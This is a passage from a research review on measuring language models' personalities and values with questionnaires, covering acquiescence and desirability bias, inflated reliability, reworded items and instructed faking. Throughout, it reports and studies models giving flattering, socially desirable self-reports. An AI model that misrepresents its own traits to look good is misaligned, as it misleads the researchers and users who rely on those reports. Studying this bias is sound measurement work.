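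The bias was larger on the risk measures (0.51) than on the personality questionnaire (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests, and how people answer them, than about risk measures. If so, a model that recognises what an item measures may answer positive and reversed items more consistently, which would reduce $a$. It could also lean further towards the approved answer, which would increase $d$. Less directional bias in newer models would then not be evidence that they answer more candidly.

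### Leaning towards "no"

Sühr and colleagues suspected that human raters had rewarded agreeable models during post-training. That would explain a lean towards agreement, but Meyer and colleagues found models leaning both ways and concluded that neither a trained habit of agreeing nor random noise explains the pattern, since each model's lean was fairly stable within a type of measure. Meyer and colleagues don't propose another cause, and they tested no models without post-training.

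Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards the word "no" when classifying legal texts in English. Five models classified the texts first by choosing between two labels and then by answering yes or no. All five answered "no" more often when asked whether they agreed with the first label. Four also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed* with it, although "no" then meant accepting the label. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

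The legal questions had correct answers and were not self-reports, so the experiment can't show how these models would rate their own kindness. It does show that a model can favour an answer word regardless of its meaning in context. Calling every such habit acquiescence would be misleading.

### Why biased answers look reliable

Directional bias can inflate alpha in models, as acquiescence can in people. It makes items keyed in the same direction correlate even if the models don't differ in the trait, and it makes items keyed in opposite directions correlate negatively after reverse-scoring.

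On a scale with only positive items, every pair adds to the apparent consistency. A balanced ten-item scale has 20 pairs of items with the same keying and 25 pairs with opposite keying, so the effects nearly cancel, and the average correlation can fall slightly below zero.

Across 29 measures, Meyer and colleagues found that the average correlation between items fell almost linearly as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose ($r = -0.95$). Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on measures with few or no reversed items. On balanced measures, consistency fell to around zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52. People's consistency also declined, but much less steeply ($r = -0.41$), and it stayed well above zero on balanced measures.

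The relevant property is response orthogonality, the researchers' term for the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. They repeated the comparison under ten prompting conditions, including showing the model earlier items and flipping the order of the answer options, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Leaving out reversed items that contained negations also made almost no difference on the personality questionnaire, so trouble with words like "not" does not explain the result.

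For desirability, reverse-keyed items give no such warning. After scoring, $d$ has the same sign in every item, just as $t$ does, so differences in self-flattery raise alpha even on a balanced scale. For $k$ items with no directional bias, and with $t$ and $d$ varying independently, alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_d^2)}{k(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_d^2) + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the random variance of a single item. With ten items, a trait variance of 0.2 and a random variance of 1, alpha is 0.67. Adding a desirability variance of 0.3 raises it to 0.83, which most researchers would consider a clear improvement, although the scale now measures flattery more than the trait. A shift of identical size in every respondent would leave alpha unchanged and raise only the average score.

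Human data show the same asymmetry between the two biases. Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, note that acquiescence can raise or lower the correlation between two items, depending on how they are keyed, but desirability always raises it. When they modelled both biases in Spanish students' answers, the estimated reliability of agreeableness fell from .63 to .46 and that of openness from .89 to .67.

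That drop doesn't measure how much of the original reliability came from socially desirable answers. Kreitchmann and colleagues suspect that their desirability factor also absorbed real differences in agreeableness, because agreeable people may score high on both. The statistical correction had the same problem as the algebra, even with four extra items written specifically to measure desirability.

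Desirability can also make separate traits look related. In *Social desirability in personality inventories* (2013), Bäckström and Björklund imagine two equally extraverted people, one of whom also responds to how flattering an item sounds. That person gives flattering items higher ratings for every trait, so the traits correlate across respondents. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* (2020), Bäckström and Björklund used more neutrally worded items and found little support for the broad factors that usually connect the Big Five.

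High alphas have already made doubtful questionnaires for models look sound. Sühr and colleagues had three models answer a newer Big Five inventory while playing 100 different characters. Average alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, but the answers fitted none of the standard factor models of human personality. The researchers concluded that the alphas were not evidence of reliability.

### What the bias leaves unexplained

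Directional bias is a serious problem for comparisons between models. If model A scores higher than model B on a questionnaire with mostly positive items, A may just tend to pick higher numbers. A tendency to pick low numbers could also explain some of the health results in O'Malley's experiment. Every item on the anxiety and depression questionnaires counts a symptom, so denying symptoms and favouring low numbers produce identical scores. This explanation fits his lifestyle questionnaire less well, because the models' scores rose there.

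The 81–90% figure describes only differences between models, so desirability could still have a large effect on their answers if it shifted them all equally. If all 56 models raised their agreeableness by a point to look good, their average score would rise by a point, but both variances, and therefore the bias share, would stay the same.

A shared shift is plausible, since models seem to agree about what is good and bad. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as concreteness and morality. They separated the judgements that all the models shared from each model's directional bias and from its particular reactions to individual words. These reactions made up 16.9% of the variance on average, so models differ in more than which end of the scale they prefer. But the share was only 4.8% for valence (how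 pleasant a word is), where the models largely agreed. If models agree as closely about which questionnaire answers people approve of, they could all lean the same way, though the study tested word ratings rather than self-reports.

Meyer and colleagues say that desirability would show up in their trait component. Their result is therefore compatible with strong desirability bias, both as a shift common to all models and as part of the 10–19% of variance they attribute to traits. Some differences between models seem to be related to desirability. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports an absolute correlation of .91 between models' scores on a desirability questionnaire and the main dimension along which their questionnaire answers varied.

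Desirability could be mistaken for directional bias if it affects the two kinds of item unequally. People tend to reject unflattering descriptions more firmly than they accept flattering ones. Suppose a model does the same, with a $d$ of 0.4 on positive items and 1.0 on reversed items, and has no directional bias. Half the sum of its answers then falls 0.3 below the midpoint, which looks like a lean towards disagreement.

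Unequal desirability is unlikely to explain most of what Meyer and colleagues found. It could produce a bias share above 50% on its own only if the models that gave the most flattering answers to positive items gave the least flattering answers to reversed ones. But it could distort the estimate for an individual model.

The clearest evidence that directional bias is not the full explanation is when scores shift toward socially desirable traits whichever way the items are keyed. GPT-4's scores still shifted that way, though less strongly, when Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed every item. A rise in $a$ alone would have moved the reverse-keyed scores in the opposite direction.

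Such a shift shows only that $t + d$ changed. To attribute the change to $d$ alone, a researcher has to assume that $t$ stayed the same between the two conditions. That assumption is reasonable for a person, who doesn't become kinder between the first question and the twentieth. It is less safe for a model, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt, and a prompt that makes it describe a kinder assistant might also make it act like one. To separate $t$ from $d$, a researcher needs either a comparison that changes the cues to the approved answer without changing the trait, or evidence from outside the questionnaire.

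## Hiding what an item measures

A model may know the approved answer to an item because it saw the questionnaire in training, or because it can work out from the wording what the item measures and which answer sounds best. Rewriting the item can interfere with both. In the main experiment of this kind, by Song and colleagues, models answered the rewritten items less consistently. Rewriting may have removed the cues to the approved answer, but it may also have made the items worse.

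### Hitting a requested score

Han and colleagues ran memory tests on 21 models, with mixed results, and also tested whether the models could produce a particular score on request. They used the BFI-44, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) and the Short Dark Triad. The PVQ-40 measures ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power, and the Short Dark Triad measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

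The prompt gave the model an item, the trait it measures, the answer options and a target score, which was the lowest, middle or highest on the scale. It also reminded the model to reverse the scoring where necessary. On a five-point scale, random answers miss the lowest and highest targets by 2 points on average and the middle one by 1.2, for an overall error of 1.73. The 21 models had an average error of 0.45 across the four questionnaires. GPT-5 averaged 0.10, and its error on the BFI-44 rounded to zero.

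Han and colleagues' results suggest that a model can hit a target score without having memorised the items and scoring rules, although they expected the skill to come from memorisation. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model than GPT-5, matched its error of 0.10 but restored only 34% of the blanked-out key words, compared with GPT-5's 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 restored 64% but missed its targets by 0.47. Anyone who understands the item and the instruction can pick the right option, so hitting a target is better evidence of comprehension than of memory.

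The same caution applies to the finding that models reproduce some questionnaires more accurately than others. The items they recalled were closer to the real wording for the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 (average similarities of 0.36 and 0.37) than for the moral and dark-triad questionnaires (0.17 and 0.24). Han and colleagues attribute this to the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 being more widely cited. But a definition of the relevant value alone has a similarity of 0.41 to a PVQ-40 item, which is higher than the models' average.

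The more important limit is that in an ordinary questionnaire, nobody tells the model which score to produce. A job applicant who knows which answers an employer wants may still answer honestly, and a model that can produce a 5 on agreeableness when asked may not use that ability when it describes itself. Han and colleagues leave it to future research whether models use this knowledge in normal testing.

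*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) offers a little evidence. It compared how well 37 models simulated human survey respondents with how well they remembered the Lithuanian wording of the questionnaires. Recall was unrelated to simulation quality (rank correlation −0.04). But 22 of the models showed no strong recall of any item, and the highest rate was 4.7%, so there was very little recall to correlate with simulation quality. The models may also have known the English versions.

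### Matching items to constructs

Song and colleagues tested whether models could recognize the construct an item measures. They showed a model an item and the definition of a construct and asked, yes or no, whether the item measured that construct. They did this for every pairing of item and construct, then calculated F1 scores, which fall both when a model misses a correct match and when it accepts a wrong one. Across seven open-weight models, the mean F1 score was 0.83 for the BFI-44, 0.80 for the BFI-10, 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.72 for its shorter version, the PVQ-21.

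For comparison, the researchers used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums or an advice column. Each question comes with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and also filled in questionnaires. A reply received a tag for a trait if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with the raters' scores on that trait. One scenario tagged for agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and it contains no obvious trait word.

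On these scenarios, the models' F1 scores were only 0.05 to 0.11. This gap somewhat exaggerates the difference in transparency, because the two sets of scores have different chance levels. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 0.33 on the BFI-44, where one construct in five is correct, but only about 0.12 on Value Portrait, where about one in fifteen is. The prompts also differed, because the researchers asked whether a BFI item measured the construct but whether a Value Portrait item *primarily* did, even though a reply could have several tags. The tags also come from statistical associations that a careful human reader might not guess from the text.

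Still, it is clearly easy to tell what the standard items measure. A sentence encoder, which turns texts into lists of numbers to compare their meanings, matched 77–81% of them to the right definition, compared with 11–26% of the Value Portrait replies.

### The same traits in everyday replies

Value Portrait was mainly meant to compare what models say about themselves with what they are likely to write. For each reply $r$ to a scenario $s$, Song and colleagues calculated $\log P(r \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce exactly that reply. To score a model on a construct, they averaged the log-probabilities of the replies tagged for that construct within each scenario, then averaged the results across scenarios, so that a scenario with several tagged replies counted no more than a scenario with one. They used these scores to rank the ten values and five traits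 for each model, and compared the rankings with those from the questionnaires.

| Rankings compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 |
| BFI-44 and BFI-10 | 0.77 |
| Generation probabilities and PVQ-40 | 0.31 |
| Generation probabilities and PVQ-21 | 0.28 |
| Generation probabilities and BFI-44 | 0.26 |
| Generation probabilities and BFI-10 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other much more than with the generation probabilities. Individual models ranged from 0.90 to −0.80 in the comparison with the BFI-10.

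The low correlations would mean little if people's questionnaire scores were also unrelated to these replies. To check, Song and colleagues went back to the human data and used some participants to tag the replies and others to test the tags. People preferred replies whose tags matched their own questionnaire profiles ($p = .001$). But the partial correlations were only 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits, so the match accounted for less than half a percent of the variation that remained after allowing for other differences. The participants were also rating replies someone else had written, which is closer to a self-report than to writing a reply. The check shows that the connection exists in people, but not how strong it should be in models.

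The generation measure is also flawed, because longer replies have lower probabilities and a value can rank low just because its replies are long. When the researchers averaged the log-probability over the number of tokens (words or parts of words), the correlations for values fell to −0.04 and −0.16, while those for traits were 0.17 and 0.14. The gap between the methods therefore remained, but the size of the correlations depends on how one scores the replies.

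Some models would also rarely have written anything like the prepared replies. Song and colleagues sampled ten replies from each model for each scenario and ranked them by probability alongside the five prepared ones. For both Gemma 3 models, in at least half of the scenarios, the most probable prepared reply ranked 11th out of 15, below all ten of the model's own replies.

In the generation profiles, benevolence came first in seven of the eight models, and universalism, which includes tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare, came first in the other. Power ranked higher than it did on the PVQ-40 in all eight, but it had been last in seven of the questionnaire profiles, where it could only stay last or rise. The two methods rank a model's values differently, but this is weak evidence that models are less prosocial than their questionnaire answers suggest.

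Questionnaire answers and generation probabilities also diverged when the models were told to answer as someone with a particular demographic identity, such as a person over 80 or a left-wing person. The models' PVQ-40 answers shifted in roughly the same direction as the real group differences in the European Social Survey, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For generation probabilities, the similarity was −0.03. The questionnaire shifts were also over three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of values within each profile. This could be because the items make it easy to recognize what they measure. A model that recognizes that an item is about tradition can directly apply a stereotype about old people.

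### Eighty-four rewritten items

Song and colleagues rewrote every item in the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to test the effect of wording. They replaced words that named or implied the intended construct with descriptions of concrete behaviour, and tried to keep the construct, answer format and keying unchanged.

In the rewritten BFI-44 items, the talkative person keeps chatting after everyone else has run out of things to say. The forgiving person meets a friend for coffee a week after the friend let them down, the lazy person puts off washing clothes until none are clean, and the rude person snaps at a waiter who is still speaking. In the rewritten PVQ-40, the item about believing in obeying rules when nobody is looking describes someone waiting for a red light at a deserted junction in the middle of the night.

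These changes hid the constructs only partly. The sentence encoder's accuracy fell from 77% to 48% on the BFI-44 and from 78% to 43% on the PVQ-40. The changes affected the language models less. Their mean F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on the BFI-44 and from 0.70 to 0.63 on the PVQ-40.

Both checks measured only whether the construct had become harder to detect, not whether the item still captured it. Song and colleagues report no independent ratings of the rewritten items' meaning and no human answers to them. Their closest evidence is that the models' profiles on the original and rewritten items correlated at 0.72 for values and 0.65 for traits. The correlation for values is about as high as the agreement between the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21, and the correlation for traits is somewhat lower than the agreement between the two BFIs.

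The researchers measured consistency with eta-squared, the share of the variation in a model's item scores that the constructs explain:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_{c} n_c(\bar{x}_c - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on item $i$ after reverse-scoring, and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all items. Construct $c$ has $n_c$ items, with average score $\bar{x}_c$. If a model gives the same score to every item within a construct but different scores to different constructs, $\eta^2$ is 1. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, $\eta^2$ can be calculated for a single respondent. If $N$ items are sorted into $K$ groups at random, the expected $\eta^2$ is $(K-1)/(N-1)$, which is 0.093 for the BFI-44 and 0.231 for the PVQ-40.

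The table shows each model's $\eta^2$ on the original and rewritten items, along with its recognition score on the original BFI-44. GPT-OSS 20B has no recognition score because it often failed to answer that test.

| Model | Recognition (F1), BFI-44 | Consistency, BFI-44 | Consistency, PVQ-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.787 → 0.532 | 0.601 → 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.519 → 0.134 | 0.669 → 0.426 |
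| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.513 → 0.315 | 0.598 → 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.733 → 0.306 | 0.715 → 0.520 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.95 | 0.619 → 0.115 | 0.339 → 0.506 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.96 | 0.323 → 0.290 | 0.580 → 0.607 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | – | 0.300 → 0.128 | 0.200 → 0.286 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.98 | 0.146 → 0.108 | 0.510 → 0.322 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.492 → 0.241 | 0.526 → 0.432 |

On the BFI-44, consistency fell in all eight models ($p = .004$), and average consistency above chance fell by 63%. On the PVQ-40, consistency fell in five models and rose in three, and average consistency above chance fell by 32% ($p = .078$). Song and colleagues therefore call the evidence strong for the BFI-44 and suggestive for the PVQ-40.

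They also compared these results with the generation probabilities, where $\eta^2$ was no higher than chance. For values, this is a difference between models and people, because human ratings of the same replies did group by value. For traits, the result is uninformative, because the human ratings didn't group significantly either.

### Consistency without recognition

Song and colleagues argue that models answer consistently because they recognise what the items measure. If so, models that are better at recognition should tend to be more consistent. On the BFI-44, the opposite was true. Gemma 3 4B was the worst at recognising constructs and the most consistent, while GPT-OSS 120B was the best at recognising them and the least consistent. The published figures for the seven models give a rank correlation between recognition and consistency of −0.75 on the BFI-44 and about zero on the PVQ-40.

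Seven models are too few to settle the question, and a model that can identify a construct when asked may not do so while answering the items. A model can also get a high $\eta^2$ without distinguishing the five traits. A model that strongly agrees with every flattering description and strongly disagrees with every unflattering one would, after reverse-scoring, get a 5 on every item for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and a 1 on every neuroticism item. Its $\eta^2$ would be exactly 1, even though its answers only separate flattering descriptions from unflattering ones.

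Gemma 3 4B's answers look somewhat like socially desirable responding. It scored between 4.4 and 4.9 on the four approved traits and 1.9 on neuroticism, whereas GPT-OSS 120B scored between 3.4 and 4.5 on the approved traits and 3.3 on neuroticism. Across all eight models, those with lower neuroticism scores tended to be more consistent (rank correlation −0.87). Part of that relationship is built into the consistency measure, $\eta^2$, which rises when the gap between neuroticism and the other traits is wide.

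The original answers may therefore be consistent less because the models recognise the constructs than because words such as "lazy" and "reliable" signal the approved answer. The rewriting changed the cues to both the construct and the approved answer, so we can't tell from the drop in consistency which kind of cue mattered.

### Lost cues or worse items

Rewriting the items changed more than their cues. "Is considerate and kind to almost everyone" could describe a chatbot, but its replacement is about greeting a doorman by name and asking after his daughter. Other new items involve laundry, airports and parties. A model could treat such an item as inapplicable, or answer as an imaginary person, so its answers might vary for reasons unrelated to whether it recognizes what the item measures.

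Concrete items are also narrower. Someone can be disorganised without losing their keys every morning, and forgiving without going for coffee. Answers to each new item therefore depend partly on habits and circumstances that don't affect the others in its group. People's answers would probably become less consistent too, in which case the drop would reflect the items and not anything peculiar to language models. Giving both versions to a human sample would show how large a drop to expect from the rewording alone.

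A third possibility is that the models' directional bias affected their answers more when the items became less clear. Of the 44 items on the BFI-44, 16 are reverse-keyed, so a tendency to agree would make the scores within a trait less consistent.

The PVQ-40 has no reversed items, so the same preference for agreeing would move all its scores together and leave $\eta^2$ unchanged. This could explain why consistency fell more on the BFI-44, although the rewriting also hid the BFI-44's constructs more effectively. Song and colleagues averaged over two orders of the answer options, which offsets a preference for the first option but not a preference for agreeing. Separating the reversed items from the others in the rewritten questionnaires, as Meyer and colleagues did with standard ones, would test this explanation.

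Rewording can also change answers simply because models are sensitive to prompts. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Unsampled Truth* by giving 13 small open models equivalent versions of the items, the instructions, the answer-option symbols and the persona description. In most of the models, changing the instructions or symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the items did. Ordinary paraphrasing therefore seems unlikely to halve consistency by itself. But turning "is talkative" into a small scene goes well beyond paraphrasing, so the comparison only partly addresses the concern about prompt sensitivity.

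One result favours Song and colleagues' interpretation over random noise. The questionnaire rankings agreed better with the generation probabilities after the rewriting, with the average correlation rising from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits. Noise should have lowered both correlations. But they could have risen simply because the rewritten items and the Value Portrait scenarios both describe concrete everyday situations. Also, with only five traits to rank, swapping two adjacent traits can change a model's correlation by 0.1 or more.

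### Models before and after instruction tuning

Song and colleagues also gave both versions of the items to four models before and after instruction tuning. Untuned models don't reliably give usable answers in free text, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the numbered options. The table shows the average $\eta^2$.

| | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten |
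|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.417 | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.192 |
| After tuning | 0.613 | 0.447 | 0.361 | 0.163 |

For values, these results support the idea that the models had relied on cues. Tuning made answers to the original items more consistent in all four models, but the average gain disappeared on the rewritten items. If the rewriting had destroyed the items' meaning, the untuned models should have become less consistent too, and on average they didn't. The untuned models' average depends heavily on Gemma 3 4B, whose consistency rose from 0.194 to 0.457 while that of the other three fell slightly. The result has a $p$-value of .0625, the lowest that four pairs of models can produce in this test.

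For personality traits, however, rewriting the BFI-44 lowered $\eta^2$ by almost as much before the models were trained to be assistants (0.187) as after (0.198). The untuned models may have learned from ordinary text which trait words belong together, or the new items may have been worse. In either case, the largest drop in the main experiment is not evidence that post-training taught the models to give consistent, approved answers.

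Tuning made the answers to the original items more flattering. Scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. The corresponding generation scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with no average change. This is good evidence that tuning affects self-reports and everyday replies differently.

### Consistent answers and approved answers

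A drop in consistency doesn't show that the answers became less flattering. Suppose a model gives the eight items of a scale four 4s and four 5s, for an average of 4.5. If it gives the rewritten versions six 5s and two 3s, the average is still 4.5, but the answers are more scattered. With other answers, the average could fall or rise while consistency dropped.

Song and colleagues report trait and value scores for the original items but not for the rewritten ones. Comparing scores on the two versions would most directly test whether hiding the constructs made the answers less flattering. Repeating the tuning comparison on the rewritten items, using average scores, would also show whether the 0.88-point rise shrinks.

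An item can hide the construct it measures and still reveal which answer is socially approved. A model may not connect snapping at a waiter with agreeableness, but most readers would know that it is bad behaviour. The rewritten conscientiousness item about delivering work on the promised day is just as flattering as "is a reliable worker". Rewriting items in this way is meant to keep models from recognising the construct, and may leave socially desirable responding largely intact.

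### Neutral wording and human respondents

Another form of masking removes the social approval attached to an item's wording but leaves the construct easy to see. Wu and Yang (2025) tried this on people in *Automated Item Neutralization for Non-Cognitive Scales*. They asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a 50-item Big Five questionnaire less value-laden while keeping the behaviour each item described. For example, "Am the life of the party" became "Often take an active role in group conversations".

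Wu and Yang randomly assigned 203 people to the original or the neutral version and analysed 100 complete responses to each. The participants also answered a short form of the Marlowe-Crowne scale, so the researchers could check whether each item had become less closely related to socially desirable responding.

Wu and Yang report significant changes for six of the 50 items, with five correlations becoming weaker and one stronger, although their tables identify only four weaker ones. With 50 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two or three such changes. The correlation that became stronger was for "Insult people", which was reworded as an admission of sometimes saying things that others might find rude. Wu and Yang suggest that mentioning other people's judgement made respondents think more about how they would look.

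Reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, rose from 0.73 to 0.79 for conscientiousness but fell from 0.67 to 0.59 for agreeableness and from 0.78 to 0.66 for openness. The declines could mean that the items had lost some of their meaning, or that they had lost a shared flattering tone that used to make the answers correlate. Either loss could also explain the drop in $\eta^2$ among language models.

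Wu and Yang then tested whether the two versions measured the traits in the same way. The same five factors fitted both, but how strongly the items related to the factors differed between versions, so the questionnaire failed a test called metric invariance. It also failed scalar invariance, which requires people with the same level of a trait to give the same average answer to both versions of an item. Wu and Yang therefore advise against directly comparing average scores between the two.

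For example, somebody who never insults anyone may still admit to occasionally saying something that others find rude. The new version of the insult item is therefore easier to agree with at the same level of agreeableness, so answers can change even if nobody is trying to look good.

These edits were milder than Song and colleagues' rewriting but still altered the measure in people. If a model's score changes after such an edit, part of the change may come from the item becoming easier or harder to agree with. Wu and Yang had only 100 people per version, so they couldn't estimate the effect of each edit precisely. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that a careful rewrite preserves the scale.

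### Deleting the words

A simpler form of masking would delete the trait word or replace it with a placeholder. Nobody seems to have published a test of how this changes models' self-ratings on questionnaire items, so the direct evidence on item masking comes from rewriting the items.

Deleting the key word from a short item can remove all its content, as with "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved." A model that remembers the questionnaire may also be able to fill in the blank. In Han and colleagues' test, GPT-5 restored the missing key word in 84% of BFI-44 items, so it could still have known what many of the blanked items measured.

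One alternative is to write new items without the revealing words. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to write Big Five items that avoid the trait's name, the names of its components and obvious derivatives of either. This prevents the simplest word matching, but the model answering the items can still infer the trait from the behaviour they describe.

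*LEX-EC* (2026) had models judge writers' personalities from longer texts, with and without some words masked, so it tested judgements of other people and not self-reports. In students' introductory posts, the models' extraversion ratings were detectably associated with the writers' personality in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt before masking, but in only two afterwards. In a larger set of essays, associations for all five traits remained detectable after masking. Longer texts can apparently lose many words and still reveal something about the writer, but a one-line questionnaire item has no words to spare.

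*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) directly compared deletion with a placeholder, but it masked facts about a fictional respondent rather than the questions. Deleting the three most influential facts changed 52.9% of GPT-5 mini's answers, and marking them "not recorded" changed 54.3%. Repeating an identical prompt changed 29.5% of answers, which makes both effects look smaller.

An earlier run in the same work withheld one fact at a time. When the most influential fact was withheld, the next-ranked fact became the best predictor of the answers in 13 of 15 cases. Something similar could happen with questionnaire items. A model that no longer sees the word "rude" could rely more on a sharp remark, an interrupted waiter or the disapproving tone of the sentence, and still give the approved answer.

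## Honest answers compared with instructed faking

In February 2026, Okada and colleagues tested nine language models with instructed faking, comparing their answers when asked to be honest with their answers when asked to impress. The difference was much smaller with a forced-choice questionnaire, but this may be partly because that questionnaire barely detects the most obvious kind of flattery.

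### Two instructions and fifty invented people

Okada and colleagues had the models answer as 50 personas rather than as themselves. Each persona was a short description of an invented person with a target score on every Big Five trait. The researchers drew the targets at random but kept the correlations between traits that are found in people, so an agreeable persona was more likely than not to be conscientious too. They described each target in a sentence of matching adjectives, graded with words such as "extremely" or "a bit", and told the model to answer as this person would.

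One of two instructions followed. The HONEST instruction asked respondents to be "as honest as possible" and to present themselves as they really are. The FAKE-GOOD instruction asked for answers that would "give a really good impression" and show them in the best possible light. The wording comes from a 1997 study of human faking by the psychologist Adrian Furnham. The persona, the items and their order were the same under both instructions.

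The nine models were three versions each of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Each model completed four questionnaires per persona, one for each combination of two instructions and two answer formats.

### Latent scores and the size of the shift

Okada and colleagues scored the answers with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that use each answer as evidence of the respondent's unobserved position on a trait, called the latent score. IRT accounts for differences between items. For example, agreeing with a statement that nearly everyone accepts is weaker evidence of a respondent's position than agreeing with one that few people accept.

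For a single statement on a seven-point scale, the probability of choosing option $k$ or higher is

$$\Pr(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda\theta - \kappa_{k-1})}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the latent score and $\lambda$ is the item's discrimination, which measures how strongly answers depend on the trait and is negative for reverse-keyed items. The threshold $\kappa_{k-1}$ sets the trait level at which an answer of $k$ or higher becomes more likely than a lower one. The researchers fitted one such model per format to the answers of all nine language models under both instructions, so scores within a format share a scale.

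They then calculated the shift for each persona $i$ on each trait $t$, and standardised the average shift:

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \hat\theta_{i,t,\text{FAKE}} - \hat\theta_{i,t,\text{HONEST}}, \qquad \tilde d_{z,t} = g_t\,\frac{\overline{\Delta}_{\cdot,t}}{SD_{\Delta_{i,t}}}$$

The effect is the mean shift over the 50 personas, divided by the standard deviation of those shifts and multiplied by $g_t$. Because $g_t$ is −1 for neuroticism and +1 for the other traits, a positive effect always means movement towards the socially desirable end of the trait.

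The effect is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, not of the scores, so it depends on how uniform the shift is as well as how large. If a model raises every persona's score by about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect is 2. If it raises them by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the effect is only 1, although the scores moved five times as far.

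### Thirty pairs of equally flattering statements

The forced-choice questionnaire drew on 98 statements from a public-domain Big Five inventory. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement 30 times for how desirable it was for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements, first minimising the largest difference in desirability within any pair and then reducing the overall difference.

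The two statements in a pair always measure different traits. Each trait appears 12 times, and each of the ten possible combinations of two traits appears three times. The largest gap in desirability is 0.18 points and the average is 0.03. These four pairs show the range, with ratings in brackets:

| First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|
| Respect others (9.00) | Remain calm under pressure (9.00) |
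| Am the life of the party (6.47) | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy (6.45) |
| Find it difficult to get down to work (1.95) | Get stressed out easily (1.93) |
| Cut others to pieces (1.00) | Dislike myself (1.02) |

The model marks which statement describes the persona better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale whose midpoint means "about the same". For comparison, it also rates the same 60 statements one at a time.

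The four-part description of an answer used earlier for reverse-keyed items shows what the pairing does. A rating of a flattering statement contains a trait part $t$ and a desirability part $d$. A choice between two such statements depends on the difference between them:

$$(t_2 + d_2) - (t_1 + d_1) = (t_2 - t_1) + (d_2 - d_1)$$

If the statements are equally desirable, $d_2 - d_1$ is zero and only the difference between the traits remains. A preference for the left or right side could still affect the choice, so the researchers randomised which statement appeared on each side.

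The constructs are still easy to recognize. "Respect others" is clearly about agreeableness, for example, but knowing this doesn't help someone who wants to look good, because the alternative looks just as good. By contrast, Song and colleagues' rewriting obscured the construct but often left the approved answer obvious.

The match depends on how accurate the ratings are. The two raters agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of .993), and their ratings of 100 trait adjectives correlated at .95 with human ratings of the same words. This suggests that their ratings reflect broad human norms, but the check used single adjectives rather than the statements themselves.

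A more serious limitation is that the raters judged desirability for adults in general. "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" both score 9.00, the top of the scale, so the ratings can't show whether one is more desirable than the other. An applicant for an accounting job might still guess which one the employer would rather hear. A model answering as a helpful assistant might similarly favor one over the other.

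### Results for the nine models

When the models rated statements one at a time, the FAKE-GOOD instruction moved the scores of all nine models towards the socially desirable end on all five traits. All 45 effects were significant at the 1% level after correction for multiple comparisons. Okada and colleagues describe the effects as comparable in size to those of instructed faking in people, but they advise caution because the human figures come from a meta-analysis that combines many questionnaires and scoring methods.

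In the forced-choice format, only four of the 45 effects were significant. The shift shrank most for the models that had shifted most on the single statements. Some models still shifted noticeably, and the larger version of a model was not reliably better than the smaller ones.

Some of the 41 non-significant effects may not be close to zero. With 50 personas and a correction for this many tests, an effect has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant. Okada and colleagues treat effects of up to 0.2 as negligible and effects between 0.2 and 0.5 as grounds for caution, so the tests could have missed effects that call for caution.

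A questionnaire could also resist faking because it measures nothing. For example, if a model marked "about the same" for every pair under both instructions, the shift would be zero. To rule this out, the researchers correlated the personas' estimated scores with their targets. Most of the forced-choice correlations were at least .50, which they consider acceptable. The correlations for single statements were often higher, but that format also had an unrelated advantage because it produced twice as many answers (60 ratings against 30 choices).

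These recovery figures come from the HONEST runs, so they show that the pairs can distinguish a sociable persona from a shy one when the respondent isn't faking. Recovery under the FAKE-GOOD instruction would be more informative for an evaluation in which the respondent has a reason to look good.

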